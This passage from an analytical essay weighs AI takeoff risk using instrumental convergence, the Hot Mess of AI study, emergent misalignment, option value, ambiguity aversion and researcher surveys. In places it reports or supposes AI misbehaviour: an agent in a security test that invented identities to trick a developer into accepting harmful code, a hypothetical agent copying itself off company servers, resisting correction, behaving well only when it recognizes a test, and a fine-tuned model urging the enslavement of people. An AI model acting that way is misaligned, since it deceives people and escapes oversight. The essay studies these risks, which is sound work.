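One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has only one possible result, another has two equally likely results, and a third has four. If the scores of the possible worlds follow a normal distribution, Sia chooses these acts 38, 33 and 29 percent of the time, respectively. Averaging over several results pulls an act's expected score towards the middle, so the act with only one possible result is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst.

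Sia also favours choices that leave it more choices later. Suppose a game offers five prizes, one a day, and ends when Sia takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, Sia takes the first only 20 percent of the time and otherwise waits. With a hundred prizes, it would wait 99 percent of the time.

Only the remaining bias, towards keeping Sia's present desires, matches Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or change them so that it will choose A. It prefers to change only if it would rather change and get A than keep its desires and get either A or B. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, Sia keeps its desires two times in three.

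These biases do not give Sia a drive to survive. Gallow imagines Sia choosing between a round of Russian roulette and a safe option that ends the game. If Sia plays and survives, the same choice comes up again. A Sia that picked a complete plan at the start and stuck to it would be much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because more of the possible plans begin with playing. He adds that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to name a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. He concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

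Keeping its desires matters most for safety, because an AI that did so might resist developers who tried to correct it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require even this. In their view, an agent is irrational in the relevant way if it has a goal and fails to take the means to it. Once it has dropped the goal, it can no longer fail in this way. They may be right about rationality, but this doesn't settle how a machine would behave. A planning program that scores possible futures by its present goal will give low scores to futures in which it stops pursuing that goal, so it will tend to avoid them.

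Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of two leading accounts supports his conclusion that AI would be dangerous. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an AI could want power without wanting it enough to cause human extinction, just as a state may seek power and still care somewhat about people in other states. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because armies and alliances also restrain states, and a superintelligence might face no comparable restraint.

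The criticism seriously weakens the attempt to predict catastrophe from intelligence alone. It weakens Christiano's argument much less, because that argument starts from how companies train AI. Companies train agents to complete long tasks, win contests or earn money, rather than giving them aims at random. Having more computing power and staying switched on help with most of these goals. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces lasting aims of that kind, and Gallow ends by calling for more empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to want, if they want anything.

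### Failures that serve no aim

One such experiment suggests that AI may often fail without pursuing any aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reasoned that a model with the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a "hot mess" would fail in a different way each time. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its error into bias, which measures how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which measures how much its answers differ from one another. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

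To illustrate the measure, suppose a model writes a program that has to pass one test. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the error is the squared distance from 1.

| Attempts that pass | Average error | From bias | From variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

A model can therefore become more reliable and more "incoherent" at once, because the measure covers only the kind of error that remains.

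Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI would behave in risky situations. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time.

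Harder problems take longer, which might have explained the pattern. So Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although they succeeded about as often.

The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

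Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their measurements do not fully support this, because bias is a poor measure of whether a model has a goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question, because its training data contained a common mistake, has an error-incoherence of zero even though it is not pursuing a goal.

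Variance is an equally poor sign that an agent has no goal. Suppose an agent does its job properly in 29 runs, then carefully copies itself to a computer outside the company in the thirtieth. The measure would count most of that error as variance, even though the agent pursued a single aim throughout that run.

A single test run can be hard to interpret. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes an unusually permissive security test in which one of Anthropic's agents invented false identities and tried to trick a real developer into accepting harmful code. The UK's AI Security Institute, which disclosed the episode, knew of no harm from it. The agent's steps fit together too well to be random, but without many repeats, nobody can tell whether it would do the same every time or only rarely.

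The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Nearly all the tasks had a clear right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improved. This is close to Christiano's fear about agents that learn to get reward by undermining human control. The main models also date from 2025, and newer ones complete much longer tasks, so their developers have evidently found ways to stop some errors from accumulating.

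Random errors are easier to reduce than bias. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. In the middle row of the table, averaging ten attempts would cut the variance from 0.25 to 0.025 but leave the bias at 0.25. Averaging requires several attempts, so it works for exam questions but not for an agent that deletes a hospital's records on its first attempt.

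Training can also give a model tendencies that its developers did not expect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions about other subjects, about a fifth of its answers were plainly misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave people or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. So what the model learned depended on the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

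This is good evidence that developers can fail to foresee what their training does, but poor evidence that the results will be neither good nor bad, because the new behaviour was recognizably bad. Researchers who know about the effect can also test for it, so it need not surprise them in the next model.

### Getting used to it

Society's reaction is the part of the strangeness that people can already observe. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the takeoff had started and that life so far was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He observed that people who are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon ask when it will write a novel. He expected people to still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s, even as discoveries came at an immense rate. He argued that exponential progress always looks vertical to people looking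 ahead and flat to people looking back.

Altman said that 2026 would probably bring systems that could find new insights, and the year's mathematical proofs support this forecast. But *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, calls him "hardly a disinterested observer" and treats his essay as partly an attempt to persuade.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that only having superintelligence, not being close to it, should make the world look weird. He also doubts that people have got used to today's AI, and thinks they mostly ignore it because they are busy and do not know what it can do. People already had families and lakes in 1000 BC, he adds, so a future could keep both and still be wildly different from the present.

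A year later, Altman's language had changed, and Axios quotes him as saying on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk says much the same, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has spoken of standing in its "foothills". They use the word differently from Vinge, who meant the arrival of minds that people could no longer model. Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which could happen while people still understood the results fairly well. Altman's essay makes dated predictions well into the 2030s, which would make little sense if he thought we had already reached Vinge's wall.

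People have adapted to AI so far, which is evidence about their ability to adapt but only weak evidence about the danger. Suppose one estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe is 1 percent a year and another is 5 percent. The chance of four years without a catastrophe, roughly the time since ChatGPT appeared, would be 96 percent on the lower estimate and 81 percent on the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should now favour the lower one by only 54 to 46. If the danger begins only once superintelligence exists, the years without a catastrophe before then are not evidence either way.

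Feeling used to a technology is even weaker evidence, because it reflects how long people have lived with it rather than what it could do. People living below a dam may stop noticing it within months, even if it is unsound. Altman says people can adapt to almost anything. Mowshowitz replies that nobody adapts to being decapitated, and that adapting won't let people outcompete something sufficiently more capable than they are.

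Altman's best argument is that change arrives in small pieces, so people can learn from each mistake. This fits a gradual takeoff, but in a sudden one people might have to respond to several new systems before learning anything from the first. AI also takes time to spread, so daily life might still feel normal after the laboratories had become unrecognizable. Noahpinion doubts that people could tell an intelligence explosion from the rapid progress they already see.

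### Strange even in hindsight

Suppose that people today read a complete and accurate description of the world fifty years after a takeoff. Almost everyone would readily call the outcome bad if everyone was dead, and good if people everywhere were healthy and free. The outcome was unpredictable beforehand only in the sense that they did not know it. In this sense, "unpredictable" describes the forecaster's knowledge and is not a third kind of outcome besides good and bad.

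An AI that was neither kind nor hostile also would not necessarily have neutral effects. A builder who drains a marsh has nothing against the frogs. How badly they fare depends on how much of the marsh the builder wants and whether anything makes the builder consider them. Gallow's result means that nobody can assume the AI would want everything people depend on, but it does not show that the AI would leave those things alone.

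Some outcomes might be hard to call good or bad even for readers who knew every fact about them. Vinge thought that a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop". It would have to grow to go on living, and eventually it might feel little connection with the person it had once been. If most people chose to become such minds, some readers would say that humanity had flourished and others that it had quietly ended. Only outcomes like this are strange rather than good or bad, and people could reach this one only if superintelligence left them alive and free to choose it.

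## Why unpredictability itself worries people

People who call AI unpredictable may mean that they don't know what it will do next, what its aims are or how society will react. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC, "We don't know what's going to happen. We should obviously be cautious," according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Going from ignorance to caution takes a further premise, because someone who had no idea what would happen would have no more reason to expect a disaster than a golden age.

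### Stopping a change halfway

Suppose a change is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100 to the people it affects. If it has to happen in one step, its expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. Someone who cared only about expected value would be indifferent between making the change and leaving things alone.

Suppose the same change comes in stages, and the first stage shows whether it is going well or badly. If it is going well, people continue and gain 100. If it is going badly, they stop and lose 10 from the damage already done and the work of undoing it. The expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−10) = 45. The odds are the same as before and nobody has become better at forecasting, so the whole 45 comes from being able to stop.

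Unpredictability is most harmful when the outcome is irreversible and the change is too quick to stop. Many people, including Christiano, fear that a sudden takeoff would meet both conditions.

In practice, an attempt to stop may fail, and the early signs may mislead. The table covers both problems and shows what happens if the stakes double. In the third row, a failed attempt to stop leads to the full loss. In the last row, people stop whenever the early signs look bad, and the signs are right 80 percent of the time.

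| How the change comes | Value if the outcome is +100 or −100 | Value if it is +200 or −200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In one step | 0 | 0 |
| In stages, and stopping always works | 45 | 95 |
| In stages, and stopping works half the time | 22.5 | 47.5 |
| In stages, with signs that are right 80% of the time | 25 | 55 |

Doubling the stakes makes the outcome more uncertain. This makes no difference to people who take the change in one step, and it helps people who can stop. Investors in risky start-ups rely on this, since they can abandon the failures early and keep the successes. Uncertainty can therefore be harmless or even useful, but it makes losing the ability to stop more harmful. In the table, that loss makes the result worse by 45 at the lower stakes and by 95 at the higher ones.

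The signs also have to be fairly reliable. With stakes of 100, signs that are right only 55 percent of the time are worthless, because false alarms do as much harm as true alarms prevent. Even a takeoff that isn't especially fast could bring signs closer to that level, for example if an AI behaved well during tests because it recognized them as tests.

### The value of keeping an option open

Economists reached the same result by thinking about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, considered developments that nobody can undo, such as a dam that floods a valley. Anthony Fisher later restated the argument in a simple form. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997), a planner can develop the land now or later, and learns at the start of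 the second period what development and preservation are really worth. The gain from keeping the choice open is:

option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

D and P are the second-period benefits of development and preservation, and E is the expected value. The first term describes a planner who learns the facts before picking the better option, and the second describes one who picks whichever option looks better on average today. The first planner never does worse on average, because both options are still available after learning the facts.

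Suppose preservation is worth 0 in the second period, and the dam is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100. A planner who waits gets 100 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 50. A planner who goes by today's averages expects 0 either way, so the option value is 50. (The staged change was worth 45 because stopping cost 10.) Building the dam immediately is worthwhile only if it brings in more than 50 during the first period, but a planner who used the average would build it for any gain at all. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, have done this.

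This argument is the strongest reason to treat unpredictability as a drawback, because it holds even for people who are not averse to risk.

Option value depends on people learning something. An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather new information. If any one is missing, the value is zero. A ten-year pause in which nobody learned anything about aligning AI would have no option value and would delay AI's benefits by ten years. If researchers can learn most from systems close to superintelligence, a takeoff in stages has more option value than a long wait before takeoff.

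The OECD text also points out that both costs and benefits can be irreversible. People who die while AI is delayed cannot be brought back, so Bostrom's calculation of the best delay counts waiting as a harm. In the dam example, preventing those deaths would be one of the first-period gains from building at once. Learning more before building would still have value, and that value has to be weighed against the harm of waiting.

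### Losses that outweigh equal gains

The calculations so far treat a loss of 100 as cancelling a gain of 100, but most people don't. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size, and in 1992 they estimated the ratio at about 2.25 for a typical participant. At that ratio, the one-step change is worth 50 − 112.5 = −62.5 and the staged one is worth 50 − 11.25 = 38.75, so being able to stop is worth about 101 instead of 45.

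Whether this is a good reason for caution is less clear, because it depends on what people count as a loss. Kahneman and Tversky also found that people facing a certain loss tend to gamble to avoid it. People who think the present is safe will see a takeoff as a threat to what they have, but those who agree with Bostrom that everyone now alive is dying of an untreated condition may see it as the only chance to avoid a certain loss.

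A better reason to worry about unpredictability is that some losses are permanent. Suppose a gamble has a 90 percent chance of doubling everything people have and a 10 percent chance of destroying it all. On average each round multiplies their wealth by 1.8, so someone who maximizes expected wealth should always play again. After 20 rounds the average is about 127,000 times the starting amount, but the chance of having anything left is only 12 percent. Declining such gambles isn't a bias, because extinction, unlike an ordinary setback, leaves no one able to try something else.

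### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk, where people know the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they don't. Hinton considers a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but adds that nobody knows how to estimate it, so this is uncertainty in Knight's sense.

Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), argued that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. He imagined an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the player does not know. The player bets on the colour of one ball, draws it, and wins $100 if the bet is right. For the first draw, the player chooses between betting on red and betting on black. For a separate draw, the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow".

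| Bet | Winning balls | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 30 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 60 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, and also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single guess about the urn justifies both choices. Preferring red makes sense if there are fewer than 30 black balls. Yellow wins either way in the second choice, so preferring "black or yellow" makes sense only if there are more than 30 black balls. In both choices people prefer the bet whose odds they know, which economists call ambiguity aversion. One explanation is that people judge each bet by its worst case. The chance of winning is 1/3 with red but could be 0 with black, and it is 2/3 with "black or yellow" but could be as low as 1/3 with "red or yellow".

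Suppose the chance that the change goes well is unknown but lies between 30 and 70 percent. Making the change in one step is then worth between −40 and +40 on average. Making it in stages is worth between 23 and 67, so it is worthwhile even at the lowest odds. More generally, the one-step change is worth making only if the chance of success exceeds 50 percent, while the staged one needs only a little over 9 percent. The odds, which Hinton thinks nobody can estimate, therefore matter much more to people who can't stop partway than to people who can.

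One critic of ambiguity aversion, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that a player could toss a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow. That gives exactly a one-in-three chance of winning, whatever the mix of black and yellow in the urn, so the player has no reason to prefer red. This works because the player can bet on either color. People can't hedge against an AI takeoff in the same way, because if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to collect on the bet.

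Judging options by their worst cases also goes wrong when every option has a terrible one. If people stopped developing AI, the worst case might be a pandemic that AI would have prevented. The rule favours caution about AI only if the worst outcome of going ahead is worse than the worst outcome of holding back.

### Dread

Some of the worry comes from how people perceive hazards. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarized studies in which people rated dozens of activities and technologies. Two factors, "dread" and "unknown", explained much of the variation in their ratings. A hazard scored high on dread if it seemed uncontrollable, deadly, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom it harmed. It scored high on unknown if it was new, hard to observe, poorly understood by scientists and slow to show its effects. People wanted stricter government regulation of the hazards they dreaded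 more.

In a comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' ratings followed the number of deaths each hazard causes a year fairly closely.

AI has nearly every feature on both of Slovic's lists. Anyone who knew his results in 1987 could have guessed that a machine smarter than people would frighten the public, whether or not it was dangerous. Public fear of AI is therefore weak evidence that the fear is justified.

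The fear can still be reasonable. Control and the possibility of catastrophe separate a change worth 45 from one worth 0, so people who react to them are reacting to something real. Newness matters only when it means that nobody knows how to stop the technology. The experts' measure, yearly deaths, also works poorly here because it misses a technology that has killed few people so far but might one day kill everyone. Slovic thought that public attitudes contained wisdom as well as error.

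He also observed that people treat some accidents as signals. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it transformed the industry because many people took it to mean that the operators did not understand their own reactor. On this view, the public cares less about how much damage OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026 than about OpenAI not knowing what its agents were doing.

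### Whether ignorance cancels out

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) only partly supports the argument that people should ignore unknown effects and decide based on what they can foresee, because unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad.

She starts from the claim that even trivial acts have enormous consequences. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' delay is enough to change which child it is. Everything that child does, and all that follows, then depends partly on the decision to stop. Each new person affects others in turn, so these effects do not fade like ripples on a pond, as some philosophers had suggested they would.

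They do not actually cancel out either. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to make the world better or worse by one unit, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero, in either direction. With a million effects, it will be about 800 units away. The good and bad effects partly offset each other, but the remainder tends to grow with the number of effects.

The unforeseeable effects can still cancel in expectation. Nobody has any reason to think that helping the old lady leads to a future tyrant and walking past leads to a future saint, rather than the reverse. If the two possibilities are equally likely, they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and walking past. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. The person should help the old lady, because her safe crossing is the only effect anybody can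 foresee.

This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, under which people should treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no more reason to believe one than another. The philosopher James Lenman rejects the principle, and it has a well-known flaw, which is that the probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all you know is that each cover has a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance of red is one half. If they are "red", "blue" and "some other colour", it is one third. Greaves thinks the principle is safe enough in cases like that of the old lady, where swapping the two acts leaves the evidence unchanged.

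A takeoff has no such symmetry. If its possible outcomes are "good" and "bad", treating them as equally likely gives a 50 percent chance of good. If they are "everyone dies", "a few people rule everyone else", "people slowly lose control" and "everyone flourishes", it gives 25 percent. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't justify the equal odds in the first example of this section, which were assumed to keep the arithmetic easy.

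A takeoff is also closer to what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, in which people have real reasons to expect both good and bad effects but no clear way to weigh them. One of her examples is a charity that prevents deaths from malaria. Saving lives might increase the population, or reduce it by encouraging parents to have fewer children, and either change could be good or bad in the long run. These effects don't cancel out as the tyrant and the saint do, because there is evidence for each. Similarly, someone can argue that AI will cure diseases and that it will escape human control, and more evidence for one does not rule out the other.

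*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If so, it is a bigger problem for everyone, including people who want to slow AI down, because a slower takeoff also has effects that nobody can foresee, such as possibly allowing time for a treaty or a war.

Even if the unforeseen good and bad effects did cancel out on average, the one-step change would only have an expected value of zero, which is where the argument began. That would not show that one step is as good as several. If people could see the total of those 10,000 effects before committing, and refuse the change when the total was negative, the choice would be worth about 40 on average instead of nothing. The gain from looking first grows with the number of unforeseen effects, and with a million of them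 it would be about 400.

### Fear of strange descendants

Robin Hanson suspects that much of the alarm about AI is the ordinary fear of change. In *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (Hanson, 2023), he writes that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until somebody describes a distant one in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. They can usually dismiss such descriptions as science fiction, but ChatGPT made that harder.

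Hanson supports this with an argument about our biological descendants. Human cultures are very flexible, and they have changed at roughly the speed of technology and the economy. He expects that speed to rise more than fiftyfold within about a century, so our descendants would soon have values very unlike ours. They might also be alive at the same time as us and more powerful than we are. He argues that people who worry about unaligned AI should worry about these descendants too, yet most of those who answered him said they feared AI far more and could say little about why.

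In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson counts culture as part of what people inherit, so an AI that learns from humans to value friendship, music and law is their descendant. He argues that natural selection favours creatures that support their descendants, even very different ones, so fighting AI because it is strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". He compares it to forbidding people to leave Earth in case their great-grandchildren in space one day outnumber those who stayed.

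Some people who worry about an unpredictable future are probably objecting to its strangeness. They would refuse the same future even if it arrived over ten thousand years, with each generation choosing its own next step. People who would accept it on those terms are objecting to the speed of the change or to having no say in it.

Hanson's comparison of a sudden AI takeover with ordinary cultural drift gives some support to people who worry about unpredictability. He lists three differences: the successors are machines, the change is much faster, and a single AI causes it rather than a whole world, which makes obsolete humans less likely to keep their property. He finds the speed implausible and doubts that it matters whether the successors are machines. He may be right about the machines, but speed and control by a single AI take away the chance to stop the process, so if a sudden takeoff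 is at all likely, the fear of it is more than a fear of change. A commenter on his post says more bluntly that "all humans die" seems like an important difference between the two futures.

The argument from evolution is weaker. Natural selection explains why people have certain instincts, but not what they should value. It also gives parents no reason to welcome descendants who kill them and all their other children. Hanson thinks such killing is very unlikely, partly because developers monitor and test AI agents "frequently and in great detail". That description was reasonable in 2023, but it is harder to accept after the attack on Hugging Face.

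### Printing and electricity

Hanson's best evidence is that people have usually benefited from not stopping changes they could not foresee. When Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type around 1450, nobody predicted the Reformation, newspapers or scientific journals. Nobody who watched Michael Faraday move a magnet through a coil of wire in 1831 could have predicted electric city lighting or computers. If unpredictability were enough reason to refuse a technology, people should have refused printing and electricity.

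Printing and electricity both arrived in stages, however. Martin Luther published his theses more than sixty years after Gutenberg's first books. Thomas Edison opened his power station in Lower Manhattan in 1882, and only about half of American homes had electricity by the mid-1920s. In the meantime, bad wiring burned down individual buildings, and people used what they learned from those fires to make later buildings safer. By 1897 the United States had a national code for electrical wiring. Unpredictability is worth having when change comes in stages like these, because the early failures are limited and people can learn from them.

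Printing is a less reassuring example of slow change than electricity. It also helped spread witch-hunting manuals and the quarrels behind more than a century of religious wars, and no government could stop that spread by closing a printing shop. Europe recovered, but many people died even though the change was slow.

Chlorofluorocarbons came closer to being an irreversible mistake. Chemists developed these gases for refrigerators in the late 1920s, and for decades they seemed safe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987, almost sixty years after the invention, governments agreed to limit them. If industry had reached the same level of production within five years, the damage might well have come before anyone knew what was causing it.

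### What researchers expect and what pace they want

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the third survey (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

The survey's latest round was published in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, before most of the events that now dominate the debate. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median chance they gave to AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The mean was 18.3 percent, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives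 16.2 percent for the earlier round. The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 49 percent of the researchers gave less than a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

Only a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to. The wording of the questions also affects the answers a great deal. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their estimate for automating every occupation did not reach 50% until 2098. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in an earlier round, objects that the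 extinction question does not specify how AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that at least one survey should find out whether most researchers share the concern.

Estimates depend even more on who is asked. Before a public talk on AI risk at Harvard University, the average audience member put the chance of the same outcome at about 50 percent, probably because worried people are more likely to attend.

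Suppose a takeoff has an 18.3 percent chance of going badly, the researchers' mean estimate, and that a bad outcome is worth −100 and a good one +100. Taken in one step, the takeoff is worth about +63 on average, so a person who weighed gains and losses equally should go ahead. To reject it, they would have to think the loss about 4.5 times as large as the gain, or nine times as large at the median estimate. Many people do think extinction is at least that much worse than a good outcome is good. But people can prefer a takeoff in stages without deciding how much worse extinction is, because being able to stop a bad course with a loss of 10 raises the average value to about +80.

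AI Impacts asked AI researchers which speed of global AI development would make them most optimistic, and as many chose faster as chose slower. The public, by contrast, leans towards a pause.

| Who answered | When | Faster, or continue | Current pace | Slower, or pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | December 2024 | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 2,100 American adults, Politico | September 2026 | 31% | not offered | 48% |
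| Adults in six countries, Politico | September 2026 | 31–40% | not offered | 45–51% |

Kommersant's *Politico* reports on a Public First poll for the news outlet Politico, in which 17 percent of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* adds results from Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. Respondents there also chose whether development should pause because AI was already advanced enough or continue for the sake of large benefits. Even among Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44 percent wanted a pause and 40 percent did not.

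Researchers and the public may differ partly because their polls were taken 21 months apart, a period of rapid progress and several alarming incidents. A newer survey of researchers weakly supports this explanation. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and found that nearly 40 percent wanted frontier development to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half wanted it to slow or stop. With so few respondents, either figure could easily be off by ten points.

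About 64 percent of the researchers in the Cybernews survey found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet almost half expected AI's long-run effect to be good. A person could consistently hold both views and want AI to go faster, because they think a good outcome is more likely, or slower, because they think a bad outcome would be permanent. Asking people only about pace doesn't reveal which of these reasons they have, and it also misses those who would accept very fast progress as long as somebody could reliably stop it.
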